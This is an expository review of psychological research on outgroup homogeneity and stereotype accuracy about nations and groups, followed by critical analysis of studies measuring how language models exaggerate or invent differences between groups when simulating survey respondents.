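In 1987, Bernd Simon and Rupert Brown reported that the effect can reverse. They randomly assigned 13- to 15-year-olds to a "blue" or a "green" group, but told them the assignment was based on a test of how well they estimated colours and numbers of dots. They also told them the size of each group, so that some believed they were in the minority. Members of the majority saw the other group as more uniform, while members of the minority saw their own group as more uniform.

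Simon and Brown suggested that belonging to a minority threatens people's self-esteem, and that a sense of unity helps them cope. Mullen and Hu also found in their meta-analysis that the usual effect weakens as a person's own group gets smaller. Other researchers reported similar reversals for groups with low status or little power.

Brauer explains a problem with most of those reports, and his own data illustrate it. Doctors rated doctors as 2.7 points more varied than hairdressers (15.6 − 12.9). Hairdressers also rated doctors as more varied, by 0.7 points (16.5 − 15.8). Doctors therefore appear to show outgroup homogeneity, and hairdressers appear to show the reverse.

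But suppose that everybody, rightly or wrongly, believes doctors to be more varied by t points. Let d be the extra variety that doctors see in their own occupation, and h the extra variety that hairdressers see in theirs. Then

t + d = 2.7

t − h = 0.7

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d + h = 2.0. We know the sum of the two biases, but not each occupation's share. Doctors could have all the bias (t = 0.7), hairdressers could have all of it (t = 2.7), or each could have half (t = 1.7).

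The same ambiguity affects comparisons between nations. In a 1993 study by Yueh-Ting Lee and Victor Ottati, Americans saw Chinese people as more uniform than Americans, but Chinese participants did not see Americans as more uniform than Chinese people. Perhaps only the Americans misjudged variety, or perhaps both groups thought that Americans vary more but also saw extra variety in their own nation.

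Comparing more groups can show whether only high-status people are biased. If so, doctors and lawyers judging each other should show a combined bias, while waiters and hairdressers judging each other should show none. In Brauer's data, the combined bias is 1.8 points for both pairs. After analyzing all 36 combinations of two judging groups and two judged groups, he concluded that all four occupations showed outgroup homogeneity, whatever their status.

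Chappe and Brauer later reviewed 64 articles, reporting 91 experiments, to see whether a group's size or status changes the effect. They required, among other things, artificial groups, random assignment and direct questions about variety. Only five studies qualified, all by Simon and his colleagues, and the reviewers allowed some leeway for two of them.

Those five experiments had mixed results. Simon and Brown's showed the reversal, but two later ones did not find that group size mattered. A fourth found that it did, but its control participants, who belonged to neither group, also saw minorities as more uniform, so the reversal may have reflected a general belief about small groups. In the fifth, only members of high-status minorities saw their own group as more uniform, which is odd if a threat to self-esteem causes the reversal. None of the five measured whether participants felt threatened.

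This is good reason to doubt the reversal but does not rule it out. Chappe and Brauer acknowledge that people have trouble identifying with groups invented for an experiment. If minorities emphasise their unity because the group matters to them, artificial groups are unlikely to show this. Natural groups matter more to their members but may actually differ in how varied they are, so neither kind of study can settle the question alone.

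### Are powerful groups really more varied?

Brauer and his colleagues suggest that high-status groups seem more varied because they actually are. Power frees people from some of the pressure to conform, so they can behave in more individual ways.

Guinote, Judd and Brauer (2002), in *Effects of Power on Perceived and Objective Group Variability*, tested this with 80 students in ten sessions. In each session, they randomly assigned four students to be "judges" and four to be "workers". The workers expected to earn $6 for solving problems, plus a bonus of up to $4 set by the judges. Before any problem-solving for pay, both groups did the same practice task and introduced themselves on camera. Everybody then rated all eight people on eight traits. Later, 78 other students watched the recordings and rated the same people. Only half of these viewing groups knew which side had power.

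| Who gave the ratings | Standard deviation among judges | Standard deviation among workers |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 1.14 | 1.19 |
| Workers | 1.15 | 0.90 |
| Observers who knew about the power difference | 1.48 | 1.28 |
| Observers who did not know | 1.57 | 1.33 |

Observers saw more variety among the judges even when they did not know who had power, so neither the observers' own position nor their beliefs about powerful people can explain the difference. The judges seem to have behaved more differently from one another. They also talked about themselves for longer, an average of 35 seconds versus 30, and mentioned more traits and interests, though these differences were marginally significant.

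The evidence is limited, because Guinote and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups when they asked the observers how similar the members of each group were, or had them draw histograms for judges and workers in general.

A real difference in variety between the groups cannot explain all the participants' ratings either. Workers saw the judges as more varied, but the judges did not see themselves that way. Applying the equations above to the table gives a combined bias of −0.30, so participants on average saw extra variety in the other group. A real difference between judges and workers would change t but could not make the combined bias negative.

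Chappe and Brauer also cite evidence from outside the laboratory. Chappe, Brauer and Emanuele Castano surveyed people in a French notary's waiting room about their tastes and habits. The five most popular radio stations accounted for 92% of the favourites named by people who had not completed secondary school, but only 48% of those named by people with at least two years of higher education. The three most popular morning drinks accounted for 88% of the answers in the less educated group and 70% in the more educated one. In another study, army officers had more varied tastes than ordinary soldiers.

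These figures concern tastes in one country, and they may not apply to moral or political attitudes.

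## How accurate beliefs about other nations are

Someone who believes that Germans are more punctual than Brazilians is comparing two averages. They may be wrong about which nation is more punctual, or right about that but wrong about the size of the difference, whatever they believe about variation within each nation. Psychologists have tested many such beliefs against data, though far more often for races, sexes and political parties than for nations.

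### Three kinds of inaccuracy

Judd and Park (1993), in *Definition and Assessment of Accuracy in Social Stereotypes*, divided errors in stereotypes into three kinds. Stereotypic inaccuracy means overstating or understating how well a group fits its stereotype. Valence inaccuracy means judging the group more favourably or unfavourably than the facts warrant. Dispersion inaccuracy means misjudging how much the group's members vary.

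Exaggerating a stereotype raises the gap ratio, and misjudging how much people within a nation vary changes the spread ratio. Valence has no separate ratio, because hostility towards a nation widens some perceived gaps and narrows others, depending on which nation actually has more of the disliked trait.

Suppose a judge estimates what percentage of a nation's people have each of four traits:

| Trait | Part of the stereotype? | Favourable? | True share | Judge's estimate | Error |
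|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| punctual | yes | yes | 60% | 70% | +10 |
| cold | yes | no | 60% | 80% | +20 |
| spontaneous | no | yes | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| careless | no | no | 40% | 50% | +10 |

The judge overestimates the stereotypical traits by 15 points on average and the other two by 5, so the stereotypic inaccuracy is 10 points. The judge also overestimates the unfavourable traits by 15 points on average and the favourable ones by 5, which makes the judge 10 points too hostile. If the questionnaire had listed only "cold" and "spontaneous", the two errors would have differed by 20 points, and nobody could have told how much of that difference came from exaggeration and how much from dislike.

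A study therefore needs traits of all four types. It also needs a standard for checking beliefs about both averages and variety, usually the self-ratings of a random sample of the group, as in the 1991 study by Judd, Ryan and Park. Members of both groups have to judge both groups. Otherwise, a researcher who finds that outsiders exaggerate can't tell whether insiders would too.

### Black and White students describe each other

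*Stereotypes and Ethnocentrism* (Judd, Park and colleagues, 1995) used most of this design to study two groups with a long history of conflict. In the first of its four studies, 46 Black and 48 White first-year students at the University of Colorado, recruited from random samples of each group, estimated what percentage of Black and of White first-years had each of 17 attributes. Attributes that fit the stereotype of one group contradicted the stereotype of the other.

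The table gives the average estimate for stereotypical attributes minus the average for counter-stereotypical ones, in percentage points. Higher numbers mean more stereotypical estimates.

| Judges | Picture of Black students | Picture of White students |
|---|---|---|
| Black students | 26.1 | 31.5 |
| White students | 15.2 | 19.4 |

Black students described White students in more stereotypical terms than they described themselves, which is the usual pattern. White students did the reverse, and even described Black students in less stereotypical terms than Black students described themselves. The pattern was the same when 50 of the students repeated the estimates about three months later.

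On average, both groups of judges also thought White students covered a wider range on the attributes. They saw White students as both more stereotypical and more varied, which is possible because the two judgements are largely independent.

White students had known far fewer members of the other group before university (3.5 on a seven-point scale, against 6.2 for Black students). If less contact led to more stereotyping, they would have given more stereotyped answers than Black students, but they did not. Perhaps they were reluctant to report stereotypes. One sign of this is that White students, like Black students, felt warmer towards their own group, yet showed little favouritism towards it when estimating attributes.

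The article reports no accuracy results, so we can't tell from it whether Black students exaggerated the differences or White students played them down.

### The case that stereotypes are accurate

Lee Jussim, a psychologist at Rutgers University, has long argued that researchers in his field called stereotypes false without checking. Jussim, Stevens and Honeycutt write in *Unasked Questions About Stereotype Accuracy* that the first study to compare beliefs about groups with suitable data appeared in 1978, about five decades after social scientists began studying such beliefs. They also point out that evidence of a real difference between groups, or of no difference, can't show whether a stereotype is accurate unless someone also measures what people believe.

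Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein (2015), in *Stereotype (In)Accuracy in Perceptions of Groups and Individuals*, summarised more than 50 studies that compare belief with reality. They count a correlation of at least 0.40 between the two as accurate. The table shows how many correlations exceeded 0.50 in studies whose criterion data matched the group being judged. It separates the average belief of a whole sample from the beliefs of individuals.

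| Beliefs about | Average beliefs | Individual beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| race | 95% | 18% |
| gender | 94% | 58% |
| political groups | 100% | 33% |
| national character | 43% | no data |

Stereotypes often correlate with the measured traits of groups at above 0.50, and only about 5% of all effects in social psychology are that large. Jussim and his co-authors therefore call stereotype accuracy one of the field's largest and most replicable findings. They make an exception for beliefs about national character. When these were checked against a standard personality test, only 4% of the correlations exceeded 0.50.

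This is strong evidence that stereotypes about race and gender are not simply myths. It is weaker evidence that people have the size of the differences right, because the correlation would be the same if people believed every difference was twice as large. For example, Americans' average beliefs about their political opponents correlate well with the truth, yet people typically overestimate the differences by at least half a standard deviation.

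The two columns of the table also differ a lot. Averaging over many judges cancels their individual mistakes, so a sample's average belief about race can be accurate even if most of its members' beliefs are not. And when a correlation is calculated across the traits of a single group, part of it reflects knowledge of people in general. Somebody who knew nothing about Canada could still guess that more Canadians own a telephone than a racehorse. To show knowledge of Canadians in particular, they would have to predict how Canadians differ from other people.

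None of these correlations measures the accuracy of beliefs about how much people vary within a nation. Jussim and his co-authors answer a related complaint, that stereotypes must be false because they don't fit every member of a group, by saying that a warm day in Juneau does not refute the belief that Alaska is colder than Massachusetts. That is a fair defence of beliefs about averages, but a person can know the average temperature in both states without knowing how much the temperature varies in either.

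They also cite evidence that people judge an individual mostly by what they know about that person and very little by the stereotype. The average correlation with people's judgements is 0.70 for what they know about the person and 0.10 for the stereotype, or 0.25 when they know nothing else. So people readily treat an individual as an exception, but they could still underestimate how many exceptions there are.

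### National character in 49 cultures

The largest test of beliefs about nations is by Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues (2005), in *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures*. They asked 3,989 people, most of them students, to describe the typical member of their own culture on 30 scales, such as anxious to calm, each matching one part of a standard personality test. They compared these descriptions with self-ratings on that test from 25,732 people in 30 of the cultures, and with 11,479 ratings of individuals by people who knew them, from 47 cultures.

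Any two raters from the same culture agreed only slightly, with a typical correlation of 0.17. But averaging the ratings of about 81 people per culture gave a very stable result, with a reliability of about 0.94. Men and women described nearly the same national character.

These shared beliefs had almost no relation to the personality scores. The median of 70 correlations across cultures was 0.04. Canadians and Americans had similar measured personalities (a profile agreement of 0.66), but their beliefs about their own national characters were closer to opposites (−0.53).

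Beliefs about the typical compatriot also differed much more between cultures than acquaintances' ratings of individuals did. On a scale where 10 points are one standard deviation, German-speaking Swiss rated their typical compatriot 28 points higher on conscientiousness than Indonesians rated theirs. The largest difference between any two cultures in the acquaintances' ratings was 8 points. Terracciano and colleagues conclude that national stereotypes, if they are accurate at all, exaggerate the differences.

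The two figures are in slightly different units, however. The standard deviation for the personality scores measures how much people vary, while the one for the beliefs measures how much opinions about the typical person vary. Those opinions may well vary less than people do, so the same difference would come to more points for the beliefs.

To exaggerate a difference, a belief must also get its direction right. Acquaintances did rate the German-speaking Swiss as more conscientious than Indonesians, by about 4 points, so that belief could be a caricature. But people in Burkina Faso rated their typical compatriot 20 points higher than Chileans rated theirs, while the measured average was 2.5 points higher in Chile. Because pattern accuracy is near zero, most of the large differences people believe in are misplaced rather than exaggerated.

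These beliefs were all about the raters' own nations. Terracciano and colleagues also cite two earlier tests with outsiders or people who knew both of the countries being compared. A panel of experts in cross-cultural psychology matched the measured traits of 26 cultures no better than chance. People who had lived in both the Philippines and the United States largely agreed on how Filipinos and Americans differ, but personality scores from the two countries did not show those differences.

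Visiting a country also seems to change people's beliefs about its inhabitants very little. Terracciano and colleagues had their non-American raters describe the typical American too, and those who had been to the United States gave almost the same profile as those who had not (an agreement of 0.91).

In a follow-up study, *The inaccuracy of national character stereotypes*, McCrae, Chan and colleagues (2013) collected 3,323 new descriptions in 26 cultures and again found only a weak relation to measured personality. People's beliefs about age and sex differences were much more accurate. McCrae and colleagues, quoted in Discover's *The Inaccuracy of National Character Stereotypes*, note that if the national beliefs were literally true, Canadians would be far more like Indians than like Americans, and Chinese people from Hong Kong would be closer to Hungarians than to mainland Chinese.

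### Do people rate themselves against their compatriots?

Perhaps the stereotypes are right and the personality scores are wrong. Heine, Lehman and colleagues argued in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (2002) that people answer questions such as "are you hard-working?" by comparing themselves with those around them. They call this the reference-group effect and illustrate it with height. If men average 5'8" in one country and 6'0" in another, a man of 5'9" feels tall in the first, while a man of 5'11" feels short in the second. A survey that asked men whether they were tall would miss most of the difference between the countries.

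Their own studies were about collectivism, the tendency to put a group's goals before one's own. Experts agreed that East Asians are more collectivist than North Americans, but self-ratings did not show it. The expected difference grew when the researchers changed the group with which participants compared themselves. It was also larger between cultural groups within one country, who presumably compare themselves with similar people, than between countries.

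Terracciano and colleagues answer that if everybody used a purely national standard, all nations would have about the same average. But the averages differ, and self-ratings and acquaintances' ratings show similar differences. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the acquaintances are usually compatriots and may apply the same local standard. Terracciano and colleagues also point out that the averages are related to independent national measures such as individualism, which is harder to dismiss.

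Later evidence is divided. In 2008, Steven Heine, Emma Buchtel and Ara Norenzayan compared beliefs about national conscientiousness with measures of behaviour, such as the accuracy of public clocks, and found that the two matched well. *How are personality judgments made?* concludes from experiments that self-ratings show only how people think they compare with others. If so, researchers cannot use self-ratings to compare populations with different reference groups.

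On the other side, *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* used two large international surveys to test whether people judge their social status only against their compatriots. If they did, self-rated status should be unrelated to national wealth, but people in richer countries rated themselves clearly higher. The effect is therefore not universal, although wealth is easier to compare across borders than diligence or warmth.

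The results on age and sex are also evidence against a strong version of the effect. People tend to compare themselves with others of their own age and sex, which should hide age and sex differences too. Yet personality tests detect these differences, and popular beliefs match them fairly well.

The dispute matters for judging language models because the World Values Survey and similar surveys rely partly on subjective scales. Suppose two nations really differ by 2 points on some trait, but the survey shows a difference of only 1 because people rate themselves by local standards. A model that gives a difference of 1.5 has a gap ratio of 1.5 and seems to exaggerate, although it understates the real difference. The risk of this error is greatest for questions about one's own character and values, and should be small for questions about concrete behaviour, such as how often people attend religious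 services.

### Why people might exaggerate

In 1963, the psychologists Henri Tajfel and Alan Wilkes asked people to estimate the lengths of eight lines. For some participants, the four shorter lines were labelled A and the four longer ones B. These participants overestimated the difference between the two sets, while participants who saw no labels, or labels unrelated to length, did not. Tajfel called this accentuation and proposed that when a trait correlates with a social label such as nationality, people likewise overestimate how much the labelled groups differ.

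He also expected lines with the same label to look more alike, but the experiment gave only weak support for that. So even with lines on a card, exaggerated differences between groups did not reliably come with reduced variety within them.

*Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) offers an explanation based on memory. In this model, people think most readily of the types that are more common in a group than in a comparison group, and they overestimate how many members are of those types. For example, people think of Florida as a state of old people, although only about 17% of its residents are over 65, because it differs most from the rest of the United States in its share of that age group.

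The model starts from the ratio of a type's share in the group to its share in the comparison group. In one version, people multiply each true share by a power of that ratio, then rescale the results to total 100%.

Suppose 30% of people in country A and 10% in country B answer yes to a question. "Yes" is three times as common in A as in B, while "no" is somewhat less common (70% against 90%). If people weight each answer's true share by the square root of its ratio between the two countries, they will believe that 46% say yes in A and 5% in B. The perceived gap is about 40 points, twice the real one.

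Perceived variety changes as well. The standard deviation people imagine is about 9% too large for A and 25% too small for B. If two groups have the same average but one is more varied, the theory predicts that people will overestimate the variety of that group and underestimate the variety of the other. In other versions of the theory, people forget the least distinctive types entirely, which often makes a group seem too uniform. The theory therefore predicts wider gaps much more firmly than it predicts flattening.

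For groups that are nearly alike, the model reduces to a simple formula:

believed mean = (1 + γ) × own mean − γ × comparison mean

γ (gamma) measures the strength of the distortion, and zero means an accurate belief. Suppose two countries average 6 and 4 on a ten-point scale and γ is 0.25. The believed mean is 1.25 × 6 − 0.25 × 4 = 6.5 for the first country and 1.25 × 4 − 0.25 × 6 = 3.5 for the second, so the gap grows from a true value of 2 to a believed value of 3. For any two groups, the gap grows by a factor of 1 + 2γ, which is the gap ratio.

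Beliefs about a country should therefore depend on which country it is compared with. If people compare the country that averages 6 with one that averages 8, they will believe its mean is 5.5 rather than 6.5. The formula is only an approximation, and it can give impossible results when the groups are very different. For countries that average 9 and 3, a γ of 0.25 puts the believed mean of the first at 10.5 on a scale that ends at 10.

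Bordalo and colleagues used cartoons to test the effect of the comparison group. Participants looked for 15 seconds at 25 girls, 13 in purple T-shirts and 12 in green, next to 25 boys. For some participants, the boys had the same mixture of colours. For others, the boys wore blue in place of green, so that only girls wore green and only boys wore blue. When only one group wore the rarer colour, 46% of participants picked it as that group's most common colour, compared with 35% when both groups wore it.

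The pooled results of their experiments, with more than 1,000 participants, are in the same direction. The effect was less consistent when the types had a natural order, as answers on a survey scale do, appearing in only three of five such samples.

They then examined real beliefs about American liberals and conservatives, using 45 moral questions and ten political issues, each surveyed in more than one year. People overestimated the difference between the two groups in 109 of 111 comparisons, by an average of 0.62 points on six- or seven-point scales. For example, when asked how much it matters morally whether someone cared for a weak or vulnerable person, conservatives averaged 4.21 out of 6, but people believed the typical conservative would say 3.15.

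One weakness is that the data on political issues compare beliefs about the Democratic and Republican parties with the views of ordinary liberals and conservatives. If the parties are more extreme than these people, some of what looks like exaggeration is accurate. The moral questions don't have this problem, since they ask about a typical liberal or conservative, and they show slightly more exaggeration (0.66 positions, against 0.59 for political issues).

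The results support the formula's direction better than its exact form. As predicted, people believed liberals were more liberal on issues where conservatives were actually more conservative, after controlling for liberals' true position. But the formula weights a group's own mean by 1 + γ and the comparison group's mean by −γ, so the two weights should add up to 1. In the pooled data, they add up to 0.38 for beliefs about conservatives (0.96 − 0.58) and 0.48 for beliefs about liberals (0.73 − 0.25). No single γ fits these numbers, so beliefs about political groups must contain some error besides exaggeration.

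### How often people exaggerate

People usually exaggerate the differences between political groups, but not those between other groups. Jussim and his co-authors found 34 published studies of beliefs about race, ethnicity and gender. They counted a belief as accurate if it was off by no more than 10% or a quarter of a standard deviation. In the studies that reported the size of errors, the largest share of the average beliefs, and often a majority, met this standard. When the beliefs were wrong, they understated real differences more often than they overstated them. One explanation the researchers suggest is that people who value equality are motivated to play differences down.

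Bordalo and colleagues describe the same literature as mixed. For race, they cite three studies that found roughly accurate beliefs and two that found exaggeration, including one by Carey Ryan, who also worked on the 1995 studies of Black and White Americans. For gender, they cite three studies that found roughly accurate beliefs and two that found exaggeration. They consider exaggeration more common in beliefs about age groups, as it is in politics. They quote the psychologist David Schneider's summary that "some stereotypes held by some people for some groups are sometimes accurate".

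No comparable count exists for nations. In studies of national character, beliefs match measured personality so poorly that most of the errors are neither exaggerations nor underestimates. Bordalo and colleagues' theory cannot explain this, because its formula exaggerates real differences and never reverses them. Political beliefs fit the theory much better, but Jussim and his co-authors found studies of them only from the United States.

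## Evidence that models exaggerate differences between groups

Psychologists had found that people exaggerate differences between groups within the United States, and researchers first looked for the same exaggeration in language models. The best evidence still comes from American politics. Tests of differences between countries came later, and their results are harder to interpret.

### Caricature in free text

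Most early tests of simulated respondents checked whether a model chose the right option. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) instead scored open-ended writing, such as comments on an internet forum. It defines a caricature as a portrait that sets its subject apart from other people (individuation) and does so by overstating features that really distinguish the subject (exaggeration), rather than by distorting everything.

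GPT-4 wrote 100 texts for each combination of persona and topic. It also wrote about each topic as an unspecified "person", and as each persona without a topic. To test individuation, Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier to tell a persona's texts from the unspecified person's. To measure exaggeration, they built a scale from the words that distinguish the persona's topic-free texts from the unspecified person's texts on the topic. A score of 0 means the persona's texts keep to the topic as closely as the unspecified person's do, and a score of 1 means they read like texts written without a topic. For example, when GPT-4 commented on computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, it wrote mostly about identity.

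The classifier could recognise all the personas. In the forum comments, exaggeration was highest for the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas, and broad topics such as health led to more exaggeration than specific ones.

The method involves no real people, so it cannot show whether the model's texts differ more than human ones would. If conservatives do bring up politics more often than others when they discuss health, part of that persona's score reflects a real difference. The score also misses stereotypes that fit the topic. The "woman" persona scored low, although some of the texts GPT-4 wrote for it described her as pleased with her new vacuum cleaner.

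Another problem with individuation is that it rises when answers lose variety. In simulated interviews, the classifier was right more than 95% of the time for every persona, and Cheng and colleagues explain that interview answers are easier to classify because they vary less.

### Where models place the American parties

*Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) asked six models to guess where Democrats and Republicans stood on ten questions from the American National Election Studies, such as whether the government or private insurance should pay for medical care. Most of the questions used a seven-point scale. The models' guesses could be compared with where Democrats and Republicans had placed themselves, and with survey respondents' own guesses about the two parties.

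The models placed Republicans further right and Democrats further left than the voters placed themselves, and exaggerated more than the human guessers did. Jeoung and colleagues estimated γ, the strength of exaggeration in Bordalo and colleagues' formula, where zero means accurate. The third column below converts γ into the factor by which the gap between the parties grows, 1 + 2γ, assuming γ is the same for both parties. The last column comes from a second survey, in which 919 people answered a questionnaire about moral values.

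| Who guessed | γ, political issues (standard deviation) | Implied growth of the gap | γ, moral values |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 (1.16) | 1.9 times | no data |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 (2.19) | 2.2 times | −0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 (1.75) | 2.5 times | 0.90 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 (1.74) | 2.7 times | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 (0.71) | 2.8 times | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 (0.86) | 4.3 times | 0.27 |
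| Gemini Pro | 1.66 (1.03) | 4.3 times | 0.45 |

Because γ is estimated from averages, lost variety cannot inflate it. The study is therefore the clearest evidence of caricature in the strict sense, where a model exaggerates a true difference. The estimates scatter widely, though, so the ranking of the models is not very informative, and Llama 3 8B is barely distinguishable from people. On moral values, it even understated how much Republicans care about loyalty, authority and purity. All six models date from 2024 or earlier.

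As in Bordalo and colleagues' data, the political questions compare guesses about a party with the views of its supporters. A model that knows the party platforms well could therefore appear to exaggerate. Comparing the models with human guessers is fairer because both answered the same question, but the humans have probably read fewer platforms.

Warning the models about this kind of error seemed to help. When Jeoung and colleagues explained it in the prompt, GPT-4's score on their index of stereotyping, κ (kappa), fell from 115 to 27 on the political questions. To calculate κ, they take the answer that the model associates most strongly with one party, work out how many times likelier the model is to give it for that party than for the other, and divide that ratio by the true share of the party's supporters who give it. κ therefore doesn't measure the gap, and it can fall sharply when few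 answers change. Suppose a model gives "7" in 40% of its answers for Republicans and 2% of those for Democrats, while 20% of real Republicans choose it. The ratio is 20, so κ is 20 divided by 0.2, or 100. If the model then gives "7" in 8% of its answers for Democrats, κ drops to 25, although only six in a hundred of its Democratic answers have changed.

### Synthetic users in 63 countries

The study by Chen and colleagues is the broadest test of exaggeration so far. They tested two Claude models (Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6) and two Llama models (3.1 8B and 3.3 70B) on 10 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, and 16 from the World Values Survey. The American profiles included political views and party, and the world profiles included country, education, age group and sex. For every profile, each model gave a single answer and, in a separate prompt, a probability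 for every option.

In nearly all comparisons, group membership explained more of the variation in the models' answers than in people's. Americans' political views explained about 10% of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation among people and up to 67% in the models' answers.

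Chen and colleagues also measured the gaps between groups directly. For each question and each way of grouping respondents, they calculated the share of each group that answered at the high end of the scale, then subtracted the lowest share from the highest. The models' median gap was 1.3 to 4.1 times the human one on the American survey and 2.0 to 4.7 times on the world survey. They counted a gap as invented if real groups differed by no more than 10 percentage points and simulated groups by at least 25. On the world survey, this happened in 28% of comparisons for Sonnet 4.6 and up to 41% for other models. On whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real answers differed by less than 5 points between education levels, and simulated answers by 74.

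Bigger models did not exaggerate less. Sonnet exaggerated the share explained more than the smaller Haiku did, and Llama 3.3 70B had the largest median increase on the world survey when it gave single answers.

The tighter link between profile and answer did not reflect better knowledge of people. On the world survey, a simple lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with similar profiles predicted 38.8% of individual answers correctly, while the models' single answers were right 17.0–24.9% of the time.

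### Was it the gap or the variety?

The share of variation explained by group (η²) may rise only because answers vary less within each group. The (b/w)² rule shows how much within-group variation would have to be missing for this to explain the American results.

For gender roles, a rise from 10% to 60–69% means that the gaps between political groups, relative to the variation within them, were 3.7 to 4.5 times as large in the simulation as among real people. The gaps themselves need not have grown if the simulated members of each group varied about a quarter as much as real ones. For confidence in banks, the factor is about 11.5, so the model widened the gap unless the simulated groups had less than a tenth of the real variation, which would make each group almost unanimous.

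On the American survey, the probability prompts brought the models' overall distributions close to the human ones, but the median rise in η² for the two Claude models was slightly larger than with single answers. If the total variety is right and group membership explains too much of it, the differences between groups must be too large. This argument is weakened because the article does not specify whether η² came from the full distributions or from the most likely answer to each prompt, and because the calculation used only three of the ten American questions.

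With four groupings, those three questions should yield 12 comparisons, but Llama 3.3 70B has only eight, although all its answers were valid. It probably gave the same answer to every profile on one question, which leaves η² undefined. If so, the index leaves out any question on which a model's answers show no variety.

Sample size is a separate problem. The table shows the average η² that would result if group membership had no effect on the answers, given the number of profiles per question in Chen and colleagues' samples.

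| Grouping | Groups | Profiles per question | η² expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex (world) | 2 | 91 | 1% |
| Education (world), if there are three levels | 3 | 91 | 2% |
| Education (world), if there are nine levels | 9 | 91 | 9% |
| Political views (US) | 7 | 99 | 6% |
| Country (world) | 63 | 91 | 69% |

Running each profile twice does not solve this, since the Claude models changed only 1–3% of their answers to the American questions between runs.

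Chance therefore cannot explain results of 60% or more for American political views, or the results for comparisons between the sexes. Whether it can explain the results for education levels depends on how many levels there are, which the article does not report. With nine levels, chance alone would produce an increase about as large as Haiku's median increase with single answers on the world survey (8.7 points).

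The country results are the hardest to judge. The appendices mention no minimum number of answers per country and no correction for small groups, yet some rule seems to have removed small groups. When 85% of Llama 3.1 8B's probability answers on the world survey were unreadable, only one of 32 possible comparisons remained. The medians also suggest such a rule, because if uncorrected country figures made up half of the comparisons, the median increase should be far above the 3 to 14 points that the models showed with single answers.

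The article also does not make clear which comparisons these are. It calls them 32 combinations of question and country, but there are only 16 questions, so they must cover two groupings, which it does not name. The increase in η² on the world survey is therefore poor evidence that models exaggerate differences between countries.

Small samples also inflate the direct measure of gaps, even though it does not divide by the variety within groups. Suppose every simulated person has a 50% chance of giving a high answer. With nine groups of ten people, the highest and lowest groups would typically differ by about 47 points by chance, so nearly every comparison in which real people agree would count as an invented split. With two groups of 45, a gap of at least 25 points would appear about 2% of the time. The 74-point gap between education levels is larger than chance would usually produce in either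 case, unless some levels contained only a handful of people.

The invented splits are probably not between countries. A split counts as invented only if real answers differ by no more than 10 points between the highest and lowest groups, and 63 countries will rarely be that close on religion, corruption or immigration. The invented splits are more likely between people of different education, age or sex.

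Sonnet also picked the wrong segment as the most extreme in 72% of the world comparisons and 50% of the American ones. A model that only enlarged true differences would still pick the right one, so some of the large gaps on the world survey must be misplaced, which is a different error from exaggeration. Abels and colleagues, who used the same survey, found that when a model answers as a person from a given country, its answers fall short of that country's real position on the map of values.

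### Stereotypes with nothing to exaggerate

In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) used a task on which real groups barely differ. They showed people abstract paintings and Rorschach inkblots, and asked for three objects, three concepts and a feeling that each image brought to mind. 300 Americans gave their own associations. For each of five social divides, another 300 people predicted what both sides would see. The divides were between Republicans and Democrats, men and women, extroverts and introverts, city and country people, and morning and night people.

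GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B did both tasks. For the first, they answered under a role prompt, such as "You are a Republican". Each model then acted as a judge and tried to identify, from the words alone, which group the words belonged to. The table shows the judges' accuracy, averaged over the five divides. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Whose words | Own or role-played associations: GPT judge / Llama judge | Predictions about groups: GPT judge / Llama judge |
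|---|---|---|
| People | 53% / 50% | 74% / 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60% / 60% | 94% / 86% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 69% / 65% | 90% / 84% |

Republicans and Democrats see much the same things in an inkblot, but GPT-4o mini predicted such different associations for the two groups that a GPT judge could identify the party from them 90% of the time. Zhao and colleagues call this "stereotype hallucination". It isn't caricature, because there is hardly any real difference for the model to exaggerate.

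Models differ from people less sharply than the name suggests. For most of the divides, the judges could hardly tell the groups' own associations apart, so people must have invented much of the difference too, although Zhao and colleagues describe the human predictions as moderate exaggerations of real tendencies. Accuracy rose by about 20 points between the two tasks for both Llama and people. But the content of the models' predictions is further from what anybody actually saw than the content of people's predictions.

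A judge that guesses from words alone relies on its own stereotypes, so its scores could miss a real difference that nobody has a stereotype about. In a better check, Zhao and colleagues found that two people from the same group gave associations hardly more alike than two people from different groups did. The models' associations were also much less diverse than people's, which may have raised the models' scores.

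The prompt also encouraged respondents to invent differences, because it falsely told both people and models that research had found significant ones between the groups. It asked about both sides at once, while the role-play named one group at a time and produced much weaker stereotypes. The study cannot separate the effect of the false claim from that of the direct comparison. But the same model can produce almost no difference between Republicans and Democrats or a very large one, depending on how a researcher words the prompt.

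The abstract also reports that the hallucination persisted after fine-tuning on real participants' answers, but the experiment behind this claim involved no further training. Zhao and colleagues put a person's answers to three images into the prompt and had GPT-4o mini predict the answer to a fourth. Its predictions were too uniform and differed little between groups. The experiment is therefore evidence of lost variety, but it did not test whether the invented group differences would persist.

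### Tests between countries

Several recent studies report that models stereotype other nations, but few show that a model exaggerates a real difference. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) had models take on nationalities from 110 countries and attribute emotions to them. It found that models often rely on familiar ideas about individualist and collectivist cultures. Those ideas may be partly true, so finding them in a model's output does not show that the model exaggerates the difference.

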